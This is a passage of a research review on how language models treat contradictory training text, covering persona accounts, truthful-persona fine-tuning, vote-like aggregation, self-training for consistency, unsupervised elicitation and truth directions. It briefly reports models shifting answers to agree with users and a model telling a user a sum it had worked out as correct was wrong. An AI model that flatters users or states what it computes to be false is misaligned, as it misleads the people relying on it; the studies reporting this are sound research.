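They also had the model assert one of these falsehoods and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by the falsehood 14% of the time. When the statement was true and the character would have accepted it, the model stood by it 65% of the time. It often backed down while still speaking in character. For falsehoods on the same topics that the character would not have believed, it stood by them only 0.5% of the time, so the role made some difference.

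These results suggest that role play in a chat model is usually shallow, and that the model keeps track of something close to truth whichever character is speaking. The mixture formula can accommodate part of this if the ordinary assistant keeps some of the probability even while the model plays Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probe might be detecting how likely a statement is to appear in text. But after more intensive character training, the model defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time, so how deep a role goes seems to depend on how it was produced. An experiment on chat models also can't show whether base models track something close to truth across their roles.

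Some contradictions occur within a single answer. Marks and colleagues report that when someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, told the user it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. People rarely write like this. The researchers' best guess is that the model had learned both that the Assistant answers "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and that it is knowledgeable, and failed to reconcile the two. They compare the model to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. That may be right, but it is difficult to test, because the theory explains consistent answers as successful role play and inconsistent ones as failed role play.

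They also distinguish a character's mistake from the author's. If someone in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right figure. Choosing a different character can fix only the first kind of mistake.

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) found another gap between what a model infers and what it does. In six models, probes could detect whether a person who shared something wanted recognition or criticism, and this also worked on base versions. Three of the six still tended to respond to the surface of the message. Anthropic itself isn't sure how much of a model's behaviour the persona account covers, or whether the account will remain accurate as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

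### A truthful persona

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) uses this view to explain how a model could tell truth from falsehood when no one has labelled its training text. No source is right about everything, but the BBC and the New York Times share many beliefs and a formal style, so a model might group them with other mostly accurate sources into a "truthful persona". If the model recognises that persona in a new context, it can give true answers even on topics it has not seen a given source discuss.

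Their experiments use TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Alpaca, a chat model from 2023, answered the questions, and an automatic judge labelled each answer as truthful or not. They then trained probes to predict this label from the model's internal state before it began answering. The best probe reached an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The probe did no better than chance when it used the model's state during the fixed instruction at the start of the prompt, and it improved as the model processed more of the question.

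So something in the question already indicates whether the answer will be true. The topic alone is an unlikely explanation. Alpaca may know more about economics than about stereotypes, but the probe also beat chance within five of the six largest categories. Questions within a category can still differ in difficulty, though. Joshi and colleagues think the probe was probably detecting the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

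In their next experiment they fine-tuned Alpaca, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of examples. One version learned the truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, and another learned untruthful answers to them. They tested both on the remaining 164 questions, which were about unrelated facts. They also used 83 questions from a separate collection of misconceptions in BIG-bench, a large set of tests for language models. As a control, they fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary questions from two other collections, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The percentages of truthful answers were:

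| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't teach a model anything about climate, so new facts don't explain the change from 39% to 74%. Practice at answering questions doesn't explain it either, because the control versions did no better than the original model. Truthfulness also improved when the researchers left a whole category of questions out of the training, such as the one covering health, law, economics and similar subjects. A fifth of the dataset worked as well as four fifths, and even 20 examples in the prompt gave a substantial improvement. These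 results fit the idea that the fine-tuning selected something the model had already learned.

The evidence is weaker on the BIG-bench questions. Truthful fine-tuning raised the score from 54% to 59%, but each figure has a margin of error of more than 10 points, so the increase could be chance. Only the drop to 31% after untruthful fine-tuning is clear. Joshi and colleagues mention that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, which makes "no" a good answer. Some of the jump to 74% may come from the model learning to say "no" more often.

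To test whether a shared persona is necessary, they built an artificial corpus of arithmetic. Each operator had two meanings, one designated as true. For instance, an operator's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction. Each equation began with a symbol for the agent who wrote it. In one version of the corpus, some agents used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time and the others at most 20%, so the truthful agents formed a group. In the other, each agent was truthful about different operators, so no such group existed.

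They trained small models from scratch on each version and held out some combinations of agent and operator for testing. When the corpus had a truthful group, a model that had seen an agent be truthful about three operators also gave the true answer for that agent on a fourth, and it gave the false answer for an agent who had been untruthful. Without the group there was no clear pattern. The model even gave the false answer for the most truthful agent on the new operator, because the agent most similar to it was wrong about that operator. Probes for truthfulness also worked better when the corpus had a truthful group.

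Further probes showed that the models had computed both answers before giving either. The probes could recover the true answer at least 91% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of agent was speaking, while probes for unrelated answers stayed below 48%. If large models work the same way, they keep both sides of a contradiction available, and the persona determines which one they express. Fine-tuning could then change which answer they give without removing the other.

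### Style, reliability and truth

One objection is that the persona may follow style instead of truth. If the model identifies the truthful persona by its formal prose, it will count a well-edited hoax as truthful, but not a correct forum post with bad grammar. Joshi and colleagues concede that although their experiments show the model can use some set of features to group truthful sources, they don't know what the features are or whether they have anything to do with truth. They reply that the features are probably "at least somewhat meaningful", because fine-tuning carried over to new subjects.

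The arithmetic experiment can't settle this, because the researchers chose at random which meaning of each operator counted as true. If they had swapped the labels, the corpus would have had the same structure and the models would have learned the same groups. The models learned that certain agents agree with each other, but inaccurate sources can also agree, as flat-Earth writers do about the shape of the Earth. Learning who agrees therefore helps with accuracy only if accurate sources agree more than inaccurate ones do, or share some other feature.

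There is some evidence that models can learn a source's track record as well as its style. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about which famous person each made-up alias stood for. Each statement began with one of two meaningless letter strings. Statements with one string always matched the questions and answers about that alias elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, each beginning with one of the same two strings, but without any questions. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when the statements had begun with the reliable string.

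Style can't explain this, since both strings were random. The effect was small, however, and there was an exception that Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain: when asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better with a string it had never seen than with the reliable one. "Reliable" also means only that a source helps to predict other text in the corpus. A source that often repeats common errors would look reliable, and one that corrects a common error would not.

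### One answer for the user

Someone who asks a chatbot about the shape of the Earth wants the correct answer. A wrong answer is of little use to them, even if it accurately predicts what a flat-Earther would say.

The usual reply is that developers should choose the speaker. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a prompt can cast the model as a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. If a user asks for the capital of France, the best way to stay in character is to say "Paris". The model has good examples to follow, because its training text often states this fact in settings where accuracy matters. Andreas makes a similar argument about question-answering systems, which need a model of one agent, while training on text produces a model of a whole population. He sees the population model as a starting point, because it has already learned how different beliefs and goals lead to different text.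 Marks and colleagues think that post-training selects the Assistant as the speaker.

Older results on TruthfulQA, which Andreas discusses, show how well this works with a prompt alone. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. When the prompt said that the answers came from a Professor Smith, who had thought about them carefully, the figure rose to 58%, though the other 42% were still untruthful. A prompt full of conspiracy theories brought the truthful share below 20%. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions, so the choice of speaker made a large difference.

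A model can only give the speaker it imitates knowledge that the model itself has. If the generally accurate sources in its training text all repeat a mistake, as Kuhn says chemistry textbooks do about Robert Boyle, the ideal textbook author will repeat it too. When good sources disagree, a knowledgeable speaker would describe the dispute, which doesn't help much if the user wants a single number, such as the height of a mountain.

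## The view that the model tallies its authors' votes and can reason its way to consistency

Given a neutral prompt, even a model that has learned who says what can only pool its sources, so the result resembles a vote. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022), the philosopher Gregor Betz and the computer scientist Kyle Richardson propose that a model's degree of belief in a sentence follows the share of authors who assert it. The model's beliefs can then be inconsistent with one another even if every author is consistent. Unlike Brette, they think a model can remove many of these inconsistencies by training on its own reasoning, without more data or parameters.

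### How consistent authors produce an inconsistent majority

Suppose three authors write about the heights of three people, called 1, 2 and 3. From tallest to shortest, author A ranks them 1-2-3, author B ranks them 2-3-1, and author C ranks them 3-1-2.

| | 1 is taller than 2 | 2 is taller than 3 | 3 is taller than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Author B | No | Yes | Yes |
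| Author C | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share who agree | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each statement has a majority of two to one, but the three majorities form a cycle, so no real heights could make all three statements true. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine opinions, call this a discursive dilemma. The three chemists who disagreed about atomic weights were in the same position. The dilemma needs at least three statements that cannot all be true, because a statement and its denial can't both have a majority.

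Betz and Richardson measure the size of a violation by taking three such statements, adding the two lowest degrees of belief and subtracting 1. Any result above zero is a violation, and here it is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. The rule is based on the idea that a conclusion should be believed at least as strongly as the weaker of its premises. "1 is taller than 2" and "2 is taller than 3" each have a share of 2/3, but the conclusion, "1 is taller than 3", has only 1/3.

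If every author has a complete ranking, 1/3 is also the largest violation possible. A consistent author can accept at most two of the three statements, so the shares of authors who accept each one can't add up to more than 2. At least one of the three majorities must therefore be two-thirds or smaller, which rules out a cycle of three when nearly everyone agrees on each statement. Longer chains allow larger majorities to conflict, so ten statements that cannot all be true could each have the support of 90% of the authors.

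One could object that shares of 2/3 are consistent if read as probabilities. If you picked one of the three authors at random, each statement would have a 2/3 chance of matching that author's ranking. Betz and Richardson's rule is stricter than probability theory, which only requires the three figures to add up to no more than 2.

The contradiction appears when a program turns these probabilities into separate answers. If it always picks the more likely answer, it produces the impossible cycle every time. If it samples each answer independently, it produces a cycle in one direction or the other a third of the time (8/27 + 1/27). A program that first picked an author and then gave all three answers as that author would never produce a cycle.

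### The simulated societies

To test the idea, Betz and Richardson invented a language with 200 names and two relation symbols, which can be read as "taller than" and "shorter than". Each simulated author held a consistent ranking of some of the names. The simulated authors wrote short texts that stated comparisons and drew conclusions from them, such as "a is taller than b, b is taller than c, a is taller than c".

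The researchers created 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. The societies differed in how much of the ranking all the authors shared. In half of them, authors could state any comparison they believed, while in the other half they had limited reach, comparing only names fewer than about 50 places apart in their ranking. Each society produced 101,000 texts, and the researchers trained a separate model from scratch on each collection. The models were T5 networks, which learn to fill in missing words. To measure a model's degree of belief, the researchers hid the relation symbol between two names and recorded the probability the model gave each symbol.

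When more than two-thirds of the authors could state a view on a comparison, the models' probabilities were close to the vote shares, with a mean squared difference of 0.010 to 0.024, or a typical gap of 10 to 15 percentage points. The fit was much worse on comparisons that few authors could state. If no author could state one, Betz and Richardson set the vote share at 0.5, but models trained on five authors typically gave one of the two answers a probability of about 93%. The models were therefore doing more than counting votes, and some of this may have been sound inference, since texts by authors with limited reach imply many comparisons they never state.

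Some models violated as many as one in five of the transitivity constraints (if a is taller than b and b is taller than c, then a is taller than c). Models tended to violate more constraints when their society's vote shares also violated more, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude that aggregating judgments sentence by sentence makes the models inconsistent, because they see no other explanation for the correlation. The correlation supports their conclusion, but it accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models.

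Limited reach also complicates the comparison, because it can create a violation without any disagreement. Suppose there is only one author, who says that a is taller than b and b is taller than c, but can't compare a with c because they are too far apart in the ranking. The vote shares are then 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 0.5 for a over c, which is a violation of 0.5. So some of the inconsistency in the vote shares comes from comparisons that authors don't make.

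Most of the models were also overconfident. Their probabilities were closer to 0 or 1 than the vote shares were, which frequency matching doesn't predict. The exceptions, models trained on many authors who strongly disagreed, were underconfident.

The experiment can't distinguish this view from the view that models learn who says what. Each test question contained only two names, so a model that could tell the authors apart would still have had to pool them. A better test would put several sentences by one author before the question and check whether the cycles disappear.

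It is also unclear how much voting explains the inconsistencies of models trained on natural language, as Betz and Richardson acknowledge. They mention that XLM-RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Writers hardly disagree about where these cities are, and tallying near-unanimous votes can't produce such a cycle, so the error looks more like a failure to learn the geography than a discursive dilemma.

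### Training on its own conclusions

Their remedy comes from reflective equilibrium, an idea that the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls developed. A person in search of reflective equilibrium compares their beliefs with one another, revises those that don't fit, and continues until the beliefs support each other. Betz and Richardson imitated this with a training loop:

1. A program selects sentences that the model strongly believes and turns them into 200 prompts.
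2. The model continues each prompt, producing five texts.
3. The program discards malformed sentences, and keeps the rest only if they come from texts with at least six well-formed sentences and a score in the top 15%. The score reflects how probable the model finds its own text.
4. The program hides the relation symbol in each remaining sentence and trains the model to fill it in.

They repeated this 600 times. Nothing in the loop checks whether a sentence is true, or whether it agrees with the others.

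The example of the three authors shows why this could work. Suppose a model whose probabilities match their votes receives the prompt "1 is taller than 2, 2 is taller than 3". In its training texts, such pairs were often followed by the conclusion, so it may continue with "1 is taller than 3", even though it gives that sentence a probability of only 1/3 when asked about it separately. Training on the conclusion raises this probability, and the violation disappears once it reaches 2/3.

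In societies with 15 authors, high diversity and limited reach, self-training reduced the share of violated constraints from about 15% to less than 4%. The remaining violations were also smaller on average. The researchers also ran the same loop with texts from the original corpus instead of the model's own and found no comparable improvement, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result.

The models didn't reduce violations of the transitivity constraints simply by moving all their probabilities to 50%, although that would have satisfied every constraint. The probabilities of overconfident models did move sharply towards 50% at first, but then moved away from it again while the violations kept falling. In the generated texts, far more sentences followed from earlier ones than contradicted them. When asked directly, the model gave a low probability to some of the sentences that followed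 from earlier ones, as the explanation requires.

Models trained on authors who disagreed a lot started with more violations than models trained on authors who largely agreed, but they also improved more. In the societies with 25 authors, they ended up with fewer violations. Betz and Richardson suggest that disagreement makes it harder for a model to memorise facts but does not stop it from learning how arguments work. If this is right, a model can still learn from a contradictory corpus what it needs to resolve the contradictions.

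A follow-up study, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), also tested whether the models' degrees of belief obeyed the laws of probability. Self-training again made the models more coherent. When the researchers introduced new evidence, models that continued to self-train adjusted their other beliefs roughly as probability theory requires.

Neither greater consistency nor a stable set of beliefs makes a model more accurate. The 2022 experiment could not have measured accuracy, because there were no real heights to compare with the rankings in its corpora. In the three-author example, a model that happens to start from "2 is taller than 3" and "3 is taller than 1" would conclude that 2 is taller than 1, and would settle on author B's ranking instead of author A's. Both rankings are consistent, but both are wrong if person 3 is really the tallest.

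### Choosing answers that fit together

More recent work has applied the idea to real questions with known answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a base model a set of claims and searched for the true-or-false labels that fit together best. Their method, internal coherence maximization, gives each complete set of labels a score:

score = α × Σ log P(label | its claim and all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

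The first part, mutual predictability, is high when the model can guess each label from the others. The second part penalises labels that break a simple rule, such as the rule that two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

The search starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or changes one label at a time, repairs any contradictions this causes, and keeps the change if the score improves. Early on, it sometimes accepts a worse score to avoid getting stuck. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

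On TruthfulQA, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 90.9% accuracy this way, compared with 92.0% when trained on the correct labels. On judging solutions to school maths problems, a smaller Llama model reached 77.0%, compared with 78.1% for correct labels. The TruthfulQA result is impressive because labels that marked every popular misconception as true might also seem to fit together, yet the model's labels were mostly correct.

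It is less clear that logical consistency was responsible. Wen and colleagues found that removing the penalty for contradictions made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, and they credit most of their success to mutual predictability. But the penalty was crucial on a task that involved judging which of two replies was more helpful, because without it the search almost always gave every example the same label.

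Some of the gain may not come from coherence. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that putting examples with random labels in the prompt was enough to close between 53% and 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Random labels don't fit together in any useful way, so they probably help by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

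*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. In its example, 30% of an imaginary population put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split evenly between mustard and other sauces on burgers, and between ketchup and other sauces on fries. Mustard and "other" therefore tie as the most popular choices for burgers, at 35% each, as do ketchup and "other" for fries. But only 17.5% of people choose both mustard and ketchup, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers.

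This definition avoids the discursive dilemma. If a model's joint probabilities match the three authors, the impossible cycle has probability zero and each author's ranking has probability 1/3. Maximising coherence therefore selects one of the actual rankings, although it can't determine which is right. As the sauces example also shows, a minority that agrees on everything can beat a majority that differs in the details, and that minority could be a group of sources that share the same false doctrine.

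Qiu and colleagues tested a version of the method on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They repeatedly had the model re-answer some of 100 maths problems, with its current answers to other problems included in the prompt. With the best setting, accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. It also rose from about 30% to 40% on problems the model had not practised on. But after many rounds the answers sometimes became unnatural, which may mean the method had pushed coherence too far.

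### Coherent but false

Qiu and colleagues address the objection that this procedure could settle on a conspiracy theory. They reply that the procedure starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned a great deal about the world from its training text. A conspiracy theory conflicts with much of that text, so it should score poorly.

This reply works well for the claim that the Earth is flat, which contradicts what the same corpus contains about time zones, eclipses and long-distance flights. It works less well for an isolated mistake, such as the textbooks' claim about Robert Boyle, because few other facts in the corpus conflict with it. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise warn that these techniques may fail where human beliefs are consistent and prominent but wrong. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the training text is enough to identify one best set of beliefs.

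One of their experiments suggests that false answers are at least harder to fit together. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of related maths problems, along with deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each solution separately. But when the researchers used it to measure how much the solutions in a group helped to predict each other, the honest ones scored higher. The deceptive solutions were written on request, though, so they may not resemble the errors that people repeat because they believe them.

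Answers can also be consistent with each other for reasons other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labelled for accuracy and political leaning. They asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters which statements were factually correct, and applied several methods that need no correct labels for the task. One repeatedly fed the model's own labels back to it as examples. Another looked for a pattern in the network's activity that gave a statement and its denial opposite values. All but one type of method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy, which suggests that these statements divide more clearly by politics than by truth.

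They found a similar problem with questions that have no factual answer. When they mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the value judgments as to the maths. They admit that this mixture is unrealistic, but the result suggests that searching for coherence may settle a dispute that should stay open.

### Whether a model ought to be consistent

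Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that inconsistency isn't a fault in a base model, although all the work above treats it as one. They distinguish between irrational things, which break the norms of rationality, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational things, such as toasters, to which those norms don't apply. A base model's task is to match its training text. If that text is incoherent, they argue, demanding coherence conflicts with the task.

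They think the norms do apply once developers have trained a model to be truthful, and a mathematical argument by the philosopher James Joyce shows why. Suppose a model gives both a statement and its denial a probability of 70%. The usual measure of error here is the sum of each probability's squared distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Whichever of the two is true, the error is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. If the model gave each of them 50%, the error would be 0.50. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. So a system that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent, although a coherent set of probabilities can still be badly wrong.

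On this account, a chatbot's first training rewarded it for matching incoherent text, and its later training made a conflicting demand by rewarding it for being truthful. When it contradicts itself, an observer can't easily tell whether it is failing to be truthful or correctly matching the text it first learned from. Hofweber and colleagues propose to distinguish these cases by training models on artificial text with a known amount of incoherence. They report that in a companion study of this kind, the model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of its training data. This agrees with Betz and Richardson's finding about models before self-training.

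A training method might also use the disagreement. *VAL-Bench* (2025), a study of whether models express consistent values, suggests that variation in the training text could indicate how firmly a model should hold each belief. For example, "vaccines are good for society" would be a strong belief and "technology is an inherent good" a weak one. The model would give up weak beliefs first when it found a conflict. According to the study, nobody can yet build such a method directly, because researchers have no operation that detects contradiction or logical consequence in a network's internal representations. Betz and Richardson's loop avoids the problem by having the model write its conclusions as text.

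## The view that regularity gives the true answer an advantage

Betz and Richardson needed an extra round of training on a model's own conclusions to make its answers consistent with one another. A more optimistic view is that ordinary next-token training already makes them somewhat consistent. True statements describe the same world, so they share patterns, and a model that has learned those patterns can predict many true statements with little further learning. Mistakes tend to be unrelated to one another. If this makes them harder to learn, a model trained on equal amounts of truth and error might be more likely to give the true answer even when nothing in the prompt indicates which answer to give.

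### Why patterns are cheap to store

The idea has a precise version in the principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. According to this principle, the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description:

total length = length of the explanation + length of whatever the explanation leaves out

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 multiplication problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly, and you want to store it in the smallest possible file. The rules of multiplication take perhaps 500 bits to write down, and the correct answers then need no extra space. If the wrong answers are random and each problem has 16 possible ones, every wrong answer takes another 4 bits, or 4,000 bits in total. But if every wrong answer is the right answer plus one, a short instruction to add one covers them all. By this argument, true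 answers should have an advantage over random errors, but not over a coherent falsehood, meaning a set of false statements that all follow one rule.

The log loss connects language models to this principle. If a model gives a piece of text probability p, a code based on the model can store that text in about −log₂ p bits, so lowering the loss also shortens the stored text. Krestnikov designed his experiments on contradictory mathematics around this connection.

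The argument has a gap, though, because storing the correct answers in little space doesn't necessarily make them more probable. Half of the solutions in the corpus are wrong, so the file also has to record whether each solution is right or wrong. That takes one bit, which is exactly the number of bits needed to encode the correct solution when it has a probability of 0.5.

Frequency matching gives the lowest loss, so the best possible compressor would show no preference for the truth. Any advantage for the truth has to come from imperfect learning. For example, a model with limited size or training time might learn the multiplication rule but not the exceptions. Even then, it could spread half of its probability over all the possible errors and leave the correct answer at 0.5.

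Like the search for coherent answers, this argument is little help with isolated facts. For example, the two heights given for Mount Bartle Frere take the same space to store, so regularity gives neither an advantage.

### Directions that track truth

If truth helps a model predict text, researchers should be able to find a trace of it inside the network. Each layer represents a token as thousands of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. A truth direction is a line through that space with true statements towards one end and false statements towards the other.

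Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for such a direction without using any information about which statements were true. They completed each yes-or-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No". They then trained a probe to turn the activations for the two versions into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising

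(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term penalises the probe for giving both versions 0.5, which would not distinguish the true one from the false one.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. A probe trained on the correct labels did much better, at 83.7%. The first probe only sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true, and the researchers scored it using whichever labelling was more accurate.

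Burns and colleagues' most relevant result comes from prompts that began with a series of wrongly answered questions. These prompts had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after). A network can therefore still carry information about the right answer when the context leads it to give the wrong one. They thought that larger models alone probably wouldn't fix this, because the problem comes from the training objective, and they agree with Brette on this point.

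A probe might be detecting probable text instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this in *The Geometry of Truth*, using simple statements and Llama-2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Negation separates the two explanations, because after "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.89. The researchers still found clear truth directions in these cases. When they copied activations from a true statement into the model while it was processing a false one, its verdict moved towards "true", so the model uses this information when asked to judge a statement.

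Later checks support the finding but limit its scope. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the Llama-2 probes with a baseline that used only the wording of the statements. When the training statements compared numbers and the test statements were about Spanish vocabulary, the baseline scored 49%, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 97%. But probes trained on "larger than" statements did badly on "smaller than" statements. They scored 7% in the 13-billion-parameter model, which means the direction was almost exactly backwards, and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

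Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found the same kind of reversal in the early layers of a newer Llama model. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" misclassified nearly all the negated versions in those layers but classified them well in the middle layers. The truth directions were reliable mainly on tasks that only required recalling a fact, and failed on tasks that required counting cities in a list or doing several steps of arithmetic.

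In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) concluded that models have both general truth directions and ones that apply only to particular subjects. Their probes transferred well between five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and fiction. Because "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counted as true, the general direction can't be only about the real world. But the probes were barely better than chance at detecting when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

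Ying and colleagues then shifted the activations along these directions to see whether the answers improved. Shifts along the subject-specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but shifts along the general direction slightly lowered it. A model may therefore have a general representation of truth without using it to produce its answers.

### How training could produce a truth direction

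No one labels statements as true or false during pretraining, so it is not obvious why a truth direction should form. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that recognises a passage as false can better predict what follows. For example, if a text says the Moon landing was a hoax, the model can raise the probability that the text will also call the Earth flat. This resembles the persona account, but the model doesn't need any clue in the style of the text.

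To test the idea, they generated training examples that each contained two facts, such as the capital of France and the nationality of Churchill. With probability ρ, both facts were correct, and otherwise a random answer replaced each of them. When there are many possible answers, a model that can tell which kind of example it is reading reduces its loss on the second fact by

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

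The saving is 0.693 nats when half of the examples are true, and 0.056 nats when 99% are.

Even the smaller saving was enough for a truth direction to form. In the main experiment, where 99% of the examples were true, a tiny network memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches of training. At that stage it also predicted the correct answer in the false examples. After about 7,500 batches, the truth direction appeared quite suddenly, and at about the same time the network began to lower the probability of the correct second answer whenever the first answer was wrong.

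The researchers worked out the mechanism in a simplified version of the network. That network compares the answer in the text with the one it has memorised. If the two match, their contributions largely cancel, leaving a smaller set of activations. The next step rescales all activations to a standard size, which amplifies what remains and makes the prediction about the next fact more confident. If the answers don't match, nothing cancels and the prediction is less confident.

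In this experiment, "true" means the answer that occurs most often with a given subject. If 99% of the examples had said that the capital of France was Rome, the same network would have learned a direction that classified Rome as "true". The result explains how a model could detect departures from what its corpus usually asserts, but what the corpus usually asserts matches the truth only where the corpus is mostly right.

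The evidence that real text clusters in this way is also thin. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labelled about 2% of the mentioned events as certainly false. Two such labels occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But in this kind of annotation, "false" normally means that the article presents an event as not having happened, which can be correct.

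They found better support in a real model, Llama-3-8B. Its probability for the correct answer to a question about someone's language was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving the activations towards the "true" end of the direction tended to raise that probability again. They built the direction from statements about the languages people speak, so it may be one of the subject-specific directions that Ying and colleagues found effective.

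This also shows why a model with a truth direction isn't necessarily more likely to give true answers. The small network learned one because it helps to predict falsehoods after other falsehoods. To find out which answer has the advantage under a neutral prompt, researchers have to measure the model's answers directly.

### One right answer against many wrong ones

For these measurements, Krestnikov generated 5,000 mathematical problems of four types: multi-step arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format. He trained models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch on this corpus, and later trained models with up to 3.08 billion parameters on larger corpora of the same kind.

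In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. A correct solution might expand 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 6x + 15 − 4x and get 2x + 15, while an incorrect one slips in the last step and gets 2x + 11. In the other version, the errors were coherent, meaning that the same false rule applied to every problem of a given type. For example, if the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, the answer to the same problem is always 2x + 5.

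A model's preference is usually measured by pair accuracy, which is how often it ranks the correct solution above one wrong solution. This measure is misleading when a mistake can take many forms. A frequency-matching model that can't predict which error will appear gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among the N possible errors. The main corpus had an average of 12 possible errors per problem, so each error would get about 0.04, and the correct solution would rank higher in every comparison. Any experiment that increases N will therefore also tend to raise pair accuracy.

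Krestnikov's corrected measure adds up all the errors that his generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

A model that only matches frequencies has a share of 50% however many forms the errors can take. The results for the main corpus, in per cent, were:

| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Random errors: pair accuracy | Coherent errors: share |
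|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

Models with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, 9 points more than frequency matching predicts. Pair accuracy for the same models was 87.4%, which exaggerates the excess about fourfold. A second corpus with a different generator gave 59.4% at the same model size. Correct answers therefore had a real but modest advantage over random errors. With a 59% share, one of two independently sampled answers would still be right and the other wrong about 48% of the time, compared with 50% for a model with no preference.

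A small model also assigns probability to answers that never appeared in its training text, and the corrected measure counts this against the correct answer. The low shares in the smaller models therefore don't mean that those models favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus without any errors, the correct answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. On the second main corpus, the advantage over random errors appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more.

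The advantage also held in larger models tested on new problems. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the true answer's share against random errors was 54.5% to 56.8%. These models assigned little probability to answers that never appeared.

### Errors that follow a rule

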